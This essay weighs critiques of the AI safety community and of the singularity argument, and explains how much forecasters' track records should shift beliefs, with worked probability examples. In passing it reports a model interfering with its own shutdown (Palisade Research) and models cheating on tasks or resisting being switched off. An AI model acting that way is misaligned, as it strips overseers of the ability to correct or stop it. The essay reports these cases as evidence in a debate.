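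*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises their thesis. They argue that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which tried to "improve" the population by controlling who had children. They also accuse people building AGI of using the language of safety to avoid accountability.

Some of the links are well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a president of the British Eugenics Society. In January 2023 Nick Bostrom apologised for a 1996 message to the Extropians' mailing list in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. But Globaia cautions in its digest of the paper that many people working on AI do not know of these ideologies, and that people associated with them do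 not all hold every view.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. Gebru and Torres apply it to people racing to build AGI, but it also covers people who want governments to ban AGI. Torres can explain some of this, because a person who thinks AGI could bring either paradise or extinction has a reason to build it before someone less careful does, but that explanation doesn't apply to people who want nobody to build it.

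The evidence that AI safety has eugenic roots is stronger than the inference that its arguments are therefore bad. Modern statistics has closer ties to eugenics than AI safety does. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", developed the idea of correlation, and the eugenicists Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher created many other standard methods. Researchers rightly use those methods to measure racial bias in AI.

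Galton's views are still a good reason to look closely at what he wrote about intelligence, where prejudice was most likely to affect his conclusions. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion deserves a similar check, because it treats intelligence as a single quantity comparable across very different minds. Chalmers restated the argument without that assumption. His version needs an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can create even better ones. That ability must also correlate with others that people care about, such as doing science or waging war. He called it an open question how strongly they correlate. The history of eugenics can help people notice this weak point, but they have to examine the argument itself to judge how serious it is.

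Critics also use the eugenic roots to explain AI safety's priorities. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Serena Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. The share about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none made it central. Silva and Oduro attribute this neglect to the field's intellectual roots.

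Their method produced part of that result. The models had to put each paper into a single class, and the instructions listed discrimination under ethics, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would almost always count as ethics, even if it was also about safety. Race was also a rare subject in machine learning as a whole. Only 254 of all the papers focused on it, and 55% of those appeared at the three ethics conferences. Habits common among machine-learning researchers could therefore explain much of the neglect.

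Silva and Oduro make a stronger argument when they ask who decides which harms count as catastrophes. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that machines replacing people as the "apex intelligence" was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. No experiment can settle how to weigh possible extinction against discrimination that is happening now, so the background and interests of the people doing the weighing matter more. But even if AI safety has the wrong priorities, its claims about what AI systems will do could still be right.

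### A community that produces its own evidence

In another 2024 paper, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied how AI safety recruits people and produces knowledge, looking at online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper begins with an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, and chooses a career to reduce risks from AI. The student ends up building language models at a technology company and reading safety research on the community's own forums.

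Their account comes closer than the other two to showing that people might believe in AI risk whether or not it was real, because it describes how this could happen. Forecasts of dangerous AI attract money and recruits, and the recruits then produce more forecasts and research. People who find the arguments unconvincing tend to leave or never join, so agreement among those who remain is weak evidence that the risk is real.

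Ahmed gave examples in a podcast interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). Some computer science professors took time off teaching with money from the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. They treated the money as an ordinary grant and did not ask what ideas lay behind it. Other people wore effective altruism merchandise but told her they liked the community more than all its ideas. Money and friendship evidently help hold the community together, though these examples do not show how much either changes anyone's conclusions.

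Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for signs of outside scrutiny. None cited an independent replication, an external audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks. With so few papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie coded the papers alone and did not code a matching sample from the rest of machine learning, which also has trouble getting experiments repeated.

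Members of the AI safety community have publicized mistakes and revised their forecasts, which they probably wouldn't do if the community were closed to evidence. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published an unflattering study of AI predictions from inside the field, and the forecasters behind *AI 2027* have repeatedly graded their own predictions and moved their dates both earlier and later. Outsiders also check some of the experiments. When Palisade Research reported that a model had interfered with its own shutdown, Google DeepMind researchers investigated and proposed a less alarming explanation.

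Beliefs about catastrophe have changed less. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, neither the worried group nor the sceptics changed their estimates much, so both sides may be set in their views. Ahmed's account is therefore a good reason to discount consensus within AI safety about the chance of extinction, but it does little to undermine published tests of how models behave.

The critics' own work also went through friendly review. Both 2024 papers appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, and contributors to the issue reviewed one another's work. Jacob Metcalf, one of the editors, explained that earlier reviewers had pressed authors not to write about power. Safety researchers who publish on their own forums have also complained that mainstream venues did not want their work. Friendly review does not make either group's findings wrong, but both groups need outside critics.

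### People who came to the worry from elsewhere

Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener gave their warnings decades before the Singularity Institute existed, and *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces the field's concern with extinction to cybernetics as well as transhumanism. People could therefore arrive at this concern without wanting to live forever or colonise space.

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, came to AI safety late. Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023. Hinton left Google in May, saying he had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away but no longer did. His own reason was that many copies of a digital model can learn different things and share them immediately, while people pass on knowledge slowly.

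Neither man had built a career on predicting doom, so a desire to defend old beliefs does not explain their change of mind. But by 2023 the arguments from singularity circles had been public for years, so their views were less independent of them than Wiener's. Their change of mind is a reason to examine the case for AI risk, but it can't settle whether that case is right, and Yann LeCun, who shared their award, saw the same advances and remained unconvinced.

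### The singularity argument on its merits

David Chalmers and David Thorstad examined the argument itself and leaned toward opposite conclusions. Both had some contact with the community. Chalmers wrote his paper because he was invited to the 2009 Singularity Summit, and Thorstad presented his at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre with close ties to effective altruism.

Chalmers thought there was a reasonable initial case for an intelligence explosion. If anything prevented one, he thought it would most likely be a decision by people, or by the machines themselves, not to continue. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over half, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years, that is, by 2040.

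Chalmers compared Turing with an average person to support the assumption that more intelligent designers will build proportionately better machines. He argued that a fairly small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replied that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He added that the comparison confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since many people more intelligent than Turing could not have done what he did.

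Thorstad added that one slow step can hold back a whole process. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work instant but the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.9 × 0 + 0.1) = 10

He also argued that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In games, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear improvement.

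Thorstad invited defenders to name a plausible measure of performance that grew exponentially. METR's time horizons, introduced in 2025, are now a candidate because they have doubled every few months. They meet his challenge only partly, because they measure one kind of work and companies have used rapidly growing amounts of computing power to achieve the gains. His point about slow steps still holds, since AI cannot equally speed up everything AI research depends on.

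For a long time, the argument got less scrutiny than it needed. In 2012 Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 authors who had commented on his paper for a journal had focused on the assumption he thought weakest. Thorstad's detailed attack on that assumption appeared twelve years later.

The singularity hypothesis matters to current claims about AI risk only if they still rely on it. Thorstad welcomed newer arguments that don't rely on it, but thought they had more to prove. If AI improves slowly, people have time to react and rival systems can check one another. If AI has only ordinary powers, such as hacking and persuasion, someone must show how these could destroy humanity. He also thought that a distant danger might be better left to later generations, though this point is weaker now that AI has advanced.

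### Did the forecasters help to build what they predicted?

Torres told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic "emerged directly out of the TESCREAL movement", and that without the movement's ideas people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI now. On this account, the profit motive explains why Google and Microsoft invested in AGI, but not why anyone set out to build it in the first place.

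The links are clearest for DeepMind. Shane Legg, one of its founders, had won a prize from the Singularity Institute for his doctoral research on machine superintelligence. He and Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit. According to the journalist Cade Metz, they hoped to meet Peter Thiel, the event's backer, and Yudkowsky introduced them. Thiel's venture fund invested early, as did Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who had started worrying about AI after reading Yudkowsky. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

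OpenAI's founders were also reacting to warnings. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That May he emailed Elon Musk that if nobody could stop AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. The email later became public in a lawsuit. Musk and Thiel were among those who pledged money when OpenAI started in December. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017.

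Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* even says that the "doomer" canon inspired Altman to found OpenAI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. He may have been teasing a critic, but the other evidence supports the same conclusion.

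Torres's claim that hardly anyone would otherwise be talking about AGI is harder to support. Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto set off the deep learning boom in 2012 with a program that recognised images. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Large companies would probably have built powerful language models anyway, though perhaps later. People from AI safety did affect the pace. Dario Amodei, for example, helped lead the work on GPT-3, which showed how much models improved when OpenAI made them larger.

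Yudkowsky tried to persuade people that superintelligence was dangerous, but his warnings led some of them to decide to build it first, which he did not want. This reflects badly on his judgement about how people would respond, but it is not evidence that the warnings were wrong.

### What is a self-fulfilling prediction worth?

Recht extends the charge from the companies' founding to current forecasts. He says scenarios such as *AI 2027* come from conversations with engineers and from speeches by executives and investors, who are spending trillions of dollars to make them happen. "They are design documents, not forecasts," he writes. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes a related effect, in which companies' constant claims that AGI is near make the present course of AI appear inevitable.

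A prediction is worth less as evidence of insight if its success was likely anyway. For example:

A hypothetical forecaster with insight has an 80% chance of correctly predicting an advance in AI, and one without insight has a 20% chance. A correct prediction therefore multiplies the odds that a forecaster has insight by 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2). If the forecasters' friends spend billions of dollars on achieving the advance, the chances might rise to 90% and 60%. A correct prediction would then multiply the odds by only 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6).

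Some evidence remains even then, because well-funded plans can fail. Governments paid for AI research in the 1960s without getting the machines that Herbert Simon predicted, and Meta spent tens of billions of dollars on the metaverse without attracting many users. Forecasters who repeat a company's plans still have to judge which plans will succeed. In 2022 Gary Marcus also knew that AI companies planned to build larger models, but he expected much less from those models. This discount has little effect on comparisons between two people who knew the same plans, such as Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano in their Olympiad wager.

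Recht's description fits only part of *AI 2027*. Companies do intend to automate AI research, but the scenario is meant as a warning, and one of its endings is a disaster for humanity. Recht replies that technologists want a machine god to rule the Earth, "either by killing us all or making us pets". Some, such as Moravec, have welcomed the idea of machines succeeding humanity, but Recht gives no evidence that any company plans to kill everyone.

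Predictions about bad behaviour should be discounted less than predictions about capabilities, because AI companies wanted more capable models but spent money trying to stop models from cheating on tasks or interfering with being switched off. The predictions about bad behaviour could still be self-fulfilling in one way. Language models learn from text that includes decades of stories and essays about machines resisting their makers, so they may be imitating what the forecasters wrote. Researchers can test this by training similar models with and without such text and comparing how they behave.

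## How much should a forecaster's record change what we believe?

A forecaster's record deserves a lot of weight when it contains dozens of clear predictions about similar events. Few people who make predictions about AI have a record like that, so a handful of hits or misses should usually change our beliefs only modestly. A bad record is a reason to give someone's opinion less weight, but it isn't evidence for the opposite opinion.

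### A worked example

A listener can learn from a record by asking how much more likely a good forecaster would be to produce it than a poor one. Suppose predictions that specify a date come true 60% of the time for good forecasters and 20% of the time for poor ones. Suppose also that the listener starts out thinking a speaker is equally likely to be good or poor.

A correct prediction is three times as likely from a good forecaster (0.6 ÷ 0.2), so it triples the odds that the speaker is good. A wrong prediction is half as likely from a good forecaster (0.4 ÷ 0.8), so it halves them. If the speaker has one hit and four independent misses:

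Odds that the speaker is good = 1 × 3 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 3 to 16

Chance that the speaker is good = 3 ÷ (3 + 16) ≈ 16%

But the four misses may all have come from one wrong assumption, such as the belief that human-level AI would arrive as soon as computers were fast enough. If we count them as one miss for that reason, the odds are 3 to 2 and the chance is 60%.

| Independent misses, alongside one hit | Chance that the speaker is a good forecaster |
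|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 16% |

Most real records fall between these extremes. Eliezer Yudkowsky's two clearly failed forecasts, about nanotechnology and about his institute's AI, probably both came from a general belief that technology would transform the world within about a decade, so they should count as more than one miss but fewer than two.

Correct predictions can share a cause too. Someone who expected larger models to keep improving could have been right about mathematics, programming and revenue because of that one idea. If one correct prediction triples the odds, three independent ones would multiply them by 27, but three that follow from the same idea would multiply them by only 3.

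When several failed forecasts relied on the same assumption, counting them as one miss does less damage to the forecaster's general reputation. But they still count directly against a new forecast that relies on that assumption, such as a new date from someone who still thinks fast computers are enough to produce advanced AI.

The listener must then decide how far to move towards the speaker's view. One simple method is a weighted average. Suppose the listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and the speaker puts it at 90%:

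Weight of 0.2 on the speaker: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%

Weight of 0.05 on the speaker: 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 90% ≈ 9%

Lowering the speaker's weight makes a large difference, but even a weight of 0.05 nearly doubles the listener's estimate, because weighted averages of probabilities give extreme opinions a lot of influence. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives about 13% with the higher weight and 6% with the lower one.

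No formula converts a 16% or 60% chance that someone is a good forecaster into how much weight their opinion deserves. The right weight also depends on whether skill at making predictions with set dates carries over to predicting catastrophe, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no sign of this in its 2022 tournament. How much the listener already knows matters too. Someone who has read the forecaster's arguments and settled on a 5% chance of catastrophe has already taken into account most of what the forecaster has to offer, and should change their estimate less than someone who hasn't read them.

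### What distorts real records

The example assumed that the listener sees all of the speaker's predictions. In practice, critics collect failures and admirers collect successes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test of forecasts about simulated worlds, shows how badly the choice of questions can mislead. For example:

If the true probabilities of a large set of events average 10%, a forecaster who knows only this average does best to answer 10% every time. But suppose a grader, without telling the forecaster, picks questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The forecaster's Brier score will then be, on average, about 0.24 worse (1/12 + (0.1 − 0.5)²) than that of someone who knows every true probability. Answering 50% every time would be only about 0.08 worse (1/12).

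The better forecaster scores worse because the grader chose an unusual set of events. Similarly, a list of famous false alarms can make people who give warnings look less accurate than they are, and a list of surprising breakthroughs can do the same to sceptics.

Forecasters also choose which questions to answer. Someone who answers only the few easy questions they feel confident about can have a better record than someone who attempts everything. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, found that good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones. Answering few questions is therefore a mild warning sign, at least in a tournament where everyone has the same questions to choose from.

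Vague wording makes many predictions impossible to score. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. After a miss, forecasters can also say that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. The second defence is common in arguments about AI. It is reasonable if the forecaster gave a range of dates in advance, as Vernor Vinge did, but much less so if they add the range only after the first date has passed. Open Philanthropy notes that even a precise long-range forecast can be hard to check, because the necessary information may no longer be available decades later.

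Most records are also too short. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) studied what best predicted the later accuracy of volunteers in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge were useful at first, but past performance became the better guide once 20 questions had been settled. Until about 40 had been settled, the number of forecasts people had made, which partly reflected how often they updated them, was a better predictor than their measured accuracy. Ray Kurzweil has made enough predictions about technology to pass that mark, but most people known for their views on AI catastrophe have not.

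A single spectacular success is especially unreliable evidence of good judgement. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Suppose a market crashes one year in ten, and a pundit predicts a crash every year. In the year of the crash, the pundit looks better than careful forecasters who didn't predict it, despite being wrong in the other nine.

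Denrell and Fang found this pattern in three years of economic forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*, where the forecasters with the boldest correct predictions did worst overall. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, who correctly predicted high inflation when most forecasters expected it to be low. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

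This finding applies well to interest rates and inflation, which usually stay close to what most forecasters expect. But AI has moved faster than most forecasters expected for the last several years. In such a field, some people who make bold forecasts may be right for good reasons, and we can check by looking at all their forecasts, including the dull ones.

### What Philip Tetlock's studies found

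Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, avoided many of these problems by asking experts for forecasts in advance and scoring all of them. He began in the 1980s and eventually collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 people whose work involved politics or economics. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same.

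Tetlock divided the experts by how they thought. "Hedgehogs" explained most things with one big idea and often called outcomes certain or impossible. "Foxes" combined many ideas and were less sure of themselves. The foxes beat random guessing by a modest margin and sometimes beat the simple rule, while the hedgehogs lost to both. Political views made no such difference. Optimists and pessimists also did equally well, according to a Long Now Foundation (2007) summary of one of his talks.

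Experts were often overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that events experts gave a 90% chance happened only about 70% of the time. He also thought the media preferred hedgehogs because confident stories attract an audience. If so, the experts the public hears most often are worse forecasters than average, and the public may conclude that experts in general are useless.

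An intelligence explosion is one big idea, and some believers speak about it with a hedgehog's certainty. So do some critics, such as Ed Zitron. Tetlock said that hedgehogs include both "doomsters" and "boomsters", so his finding favours neither side. It is a reason to distrust extreme confidence from anyone. It is weaker evidence about whether a particular big idea is true, because his experts answered questions on many subjects, and someone who applies a good idea to all of them will get many answers wrong.

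Tetlock's later work showed that a forecaster's accuracy can last. In forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011, his team picked out the best performers each year and called them superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. If they had merely been lucky, most would have dropped back towards the average. About 70% kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

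These questions mostly concerned world events within the next year or so. Superforecasters later did badly at forecasting AI benchmark results, so their skill does not carry over equally to every subject. Experts showed the same limit in a study of much longer forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked 47 people for predictions up to 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored these predictions in 2022 and reported the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

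| Subject | Experts' average Brier score | Non-experts' average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries would declare nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Which borders would change | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly did better than people from other fields, and they did so without raising more false alarms. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of getting nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage. The samples were small, with only 15 proliferation experts, and participants spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance.

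The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which is the closest these studies come to a forecast of catastrophe. The proliferation experts gave 5% for the next ten years and the others gave 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. A nuclear war by 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with the experts scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73 (lower is better). Over a hundred years the two groups gave almost the same estimate, 40% and 42%, so knowing who had the better record would have made little difference to anyone's view of the century.

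### False alarms and true warnings

People often judge AI warnings by the record of earlier warnings from other people. Recht, for instance, compares them with Paul Ehrlich's forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Farmers instead grew much more food from new varieties of wheat and rice. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years, after inflation, and he lost. Both errors came from underestimating how well people would respond to shortages.

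Other warnings were right. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, where far more ozone had been lost than the models had predicted. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

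The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and realised that it might make a bomb possible. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, he at first wrongly suspected that beryllium might produce a chain reaction, and he found little support for a large research project. In late 1938, chemists in Germany discovered that uranium atoms can split. Someone judging Szilard's record in 1937 would have found a wrong guess about the element and no successes.

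Szilard's case is also partly a false alarm. He was right that a chain reaction was possible, but he feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and the German project never came close. The millennium bug is hard to classify too, since nobody can be sure how much the repairs prevented. The totals of false alarms and true warnings depend on how we classify cases like these.

In 2024 Scott Alexander criticised arguing from a list of failures, in response to a claim that AI would be safe because people had once worried needlessly about coffee. He pointed out that people had worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, so a list of needless worries proves nothing by itself. It would be useful only if someone had shown that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers among cases similar to AI. The way the examples were chosen also matters, because everybody already knew that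 some false alarms existed, and finding one by looking for it tells the listener almost nothing.

Alexander admitted that his own side makes the same mistake. Stuart Russell likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The story is a good reply to someone who is completely certain that superintelligence is impossible, but few people are that certain. It also doesn't show how likely superintelligence is to arrive soon.

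A careful count could still give a starting point. If only one in twenty comparable warnings had proved right, a listener who knew nothing else about a new one should give it a 5% chance. But it is hard to decide which warnings are comparable. Religious prophecies of the end of the world have all failed, while scientists who could explain how a danger works and test part of the explanation have done much better. AI warnings resemble both groups in some ways, and choosing which group to compare them with changes the starting point more than any one forecaster's record would. After that, the listener should rely on evidence about AI itself.

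### Ignore, discount, correct or average

Ignoring records and judging only the arguments is right when the listener can check the claim directly. Nobody needs to know a mathematician's past mistakes if a computer has verified the proof, and people who distrust the researchers behind an experiment on shutdown can repeat it themselves. This policy works less well for long arguments about systems that do not exist yet, since a clever speaker can make a weak step sound convincing. In the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel said that people, especially non-experts, should form their views partly from arguments and partly from others' opinions, so both the arguments and the records matter.

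A second policy is to discount the speaker. This suits bare numbers, such as "above 10%", where the listener has only the speaker's judgement to rely on. The discount should be large if the speaker has made several independent errors about similar questions and has not changed methods since. The listener should then move back towards what they would have believed without the speaker. People often go further and treat a discredited person's warning as a reason to feel safe, which makes sense only if that person is wrong more often than chance would predict.

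Richard Ngo preferred a third policy, correcting a known bias and keeping the content. *Learning to Interpret Forecasts* (2026) describes this situation with a model in which each forecast mixes evidence with a fixed tendency towards one level. For example:

If a forecaster always leans towards "ten years" and gives that habit the same weight as her evidence, then when she says AGI will arrive in 15 years, her evidence pointed to 20, because 15 is halfway between 10 and 20. If she gives the habit four-fifths of the weight, the same forecast means that her evidence pointed to 35. In that case, a listener who misjudges her habitual answer by one year will misjudge what her evidence pointed to by four.

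Correcting for a forecaster's bias works well when the bias is moderate and there are enough forecasts to measure it. Benjamin Todd observed that what company leaders promise in six months takes six to eighteen. Listeners can use this observation because leaders make such promises often. Nobody can measure the bias in an estimate of extinction that way. Listeners can still correct roughly for overconfidence, but should admit that the size of the correction is a guess.

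The fourth policy is to average forecasts from a broad pool of people. Averaging helps because people's random errors partly cancel out, and in Tetlock's 25-year study the average beat most individuals. It helps more if better forecasters get more weight. In the tournament that Himmelstein and colleagues studied, weighting people by estimated skill improved the group's Brier score from 0.27 to about 0.24. But as *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) notes, finding skilled forecasters usually takes a history of settled questions, which forecasters of catastrophe lack.

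The method of averaging matters a lot when opinions are far apart. Suppose ten people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 95%. The mean is 14%, and the 95% answer accounts for about two-thirds of it. Dropping the highest and lowest answers gives 6%, and the median is 4%. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) cites evidence that trimmed averages are more accurate than simple ones, especially when forecasts vary widely. However, trimming can also discard a correct opinion, as it probably would have done with Szilard's in a survey of physicists in 1935.

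Averaging forecasts cannot remove an error that all the forecasters share. The surveys that put AI's mathematical successes decades too late are an example. Ten people who have copied one another also do not provide ten independent opinions. Ngo warned in the same discussion that people who do original thinking could lose all influence if everyone else deferred to people who were themselves deferring. Garfinkel thought that averaging the views of smart people who had studied AI risk for a long time would be better than following Yudkowsky. But he suspected that this group would overestimate the danger, because people who find the arguments convincing are more likely to study them. A broad pool should therefore include informed people who looked at the arguments and went back to other work.

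People with little time will usually do best to rely on an average of many forecasts, adjusted for any well-documented bias. Those who can study the subject should spend their time on the arguments and experiments, and use forecasters' records mainly to decide whose arguments to read first.

### When a modest probability is enough

In 1939 Szilard asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to tell Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, that a chain reaction in uranium might be possible. According to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), Fermi replied "Nuts!" When they asked why, he said the possibility was remote, perhaps 10%. Rabi answered that a 10% chance was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Fermi thought caution meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing. Three years later, Fermi and Szilard helped build the first reactor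 to sustain a chain reaction.

The supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, retells the story but warns against applying it to every remote possibility. Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on its cost as well as on the probability:

A precaution is worth its cost if: cost < chance of catastrophe × share of the risk it removes × size of the loss

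Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk. The measure is worth up to 22 units to the listener who gave the speaker a weight of 0.2, about 9 units to the one who gave a weight of 0.05, and 5 units to one who ignored the speaker. All three should pay for a measure that costs 3 units, such as better testing, but only the first should pay for one that costs 15, which might be a long pause in development. The speaker's record therefore matters most in decisions about expensive measures.

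The calculation assumes that the precaution does no harm. Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, so he pressed the American government to act, and the United States built one itself. A precaution against AI could also backfire, for example by leaving development to less careful companies.

Gardner and Tetlock recommend preparing for events whose timing nobody can predict. An earthquake killed 181 people in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2011, while a stronger one in Haiti the year before had killed hundreds of thousands. Much of the difference in deaths came from New Zealand's sturdier buildings. No one had predicted the day of either earthquake, but engineers could write New Zealand's building rules without knowing when one would happen.
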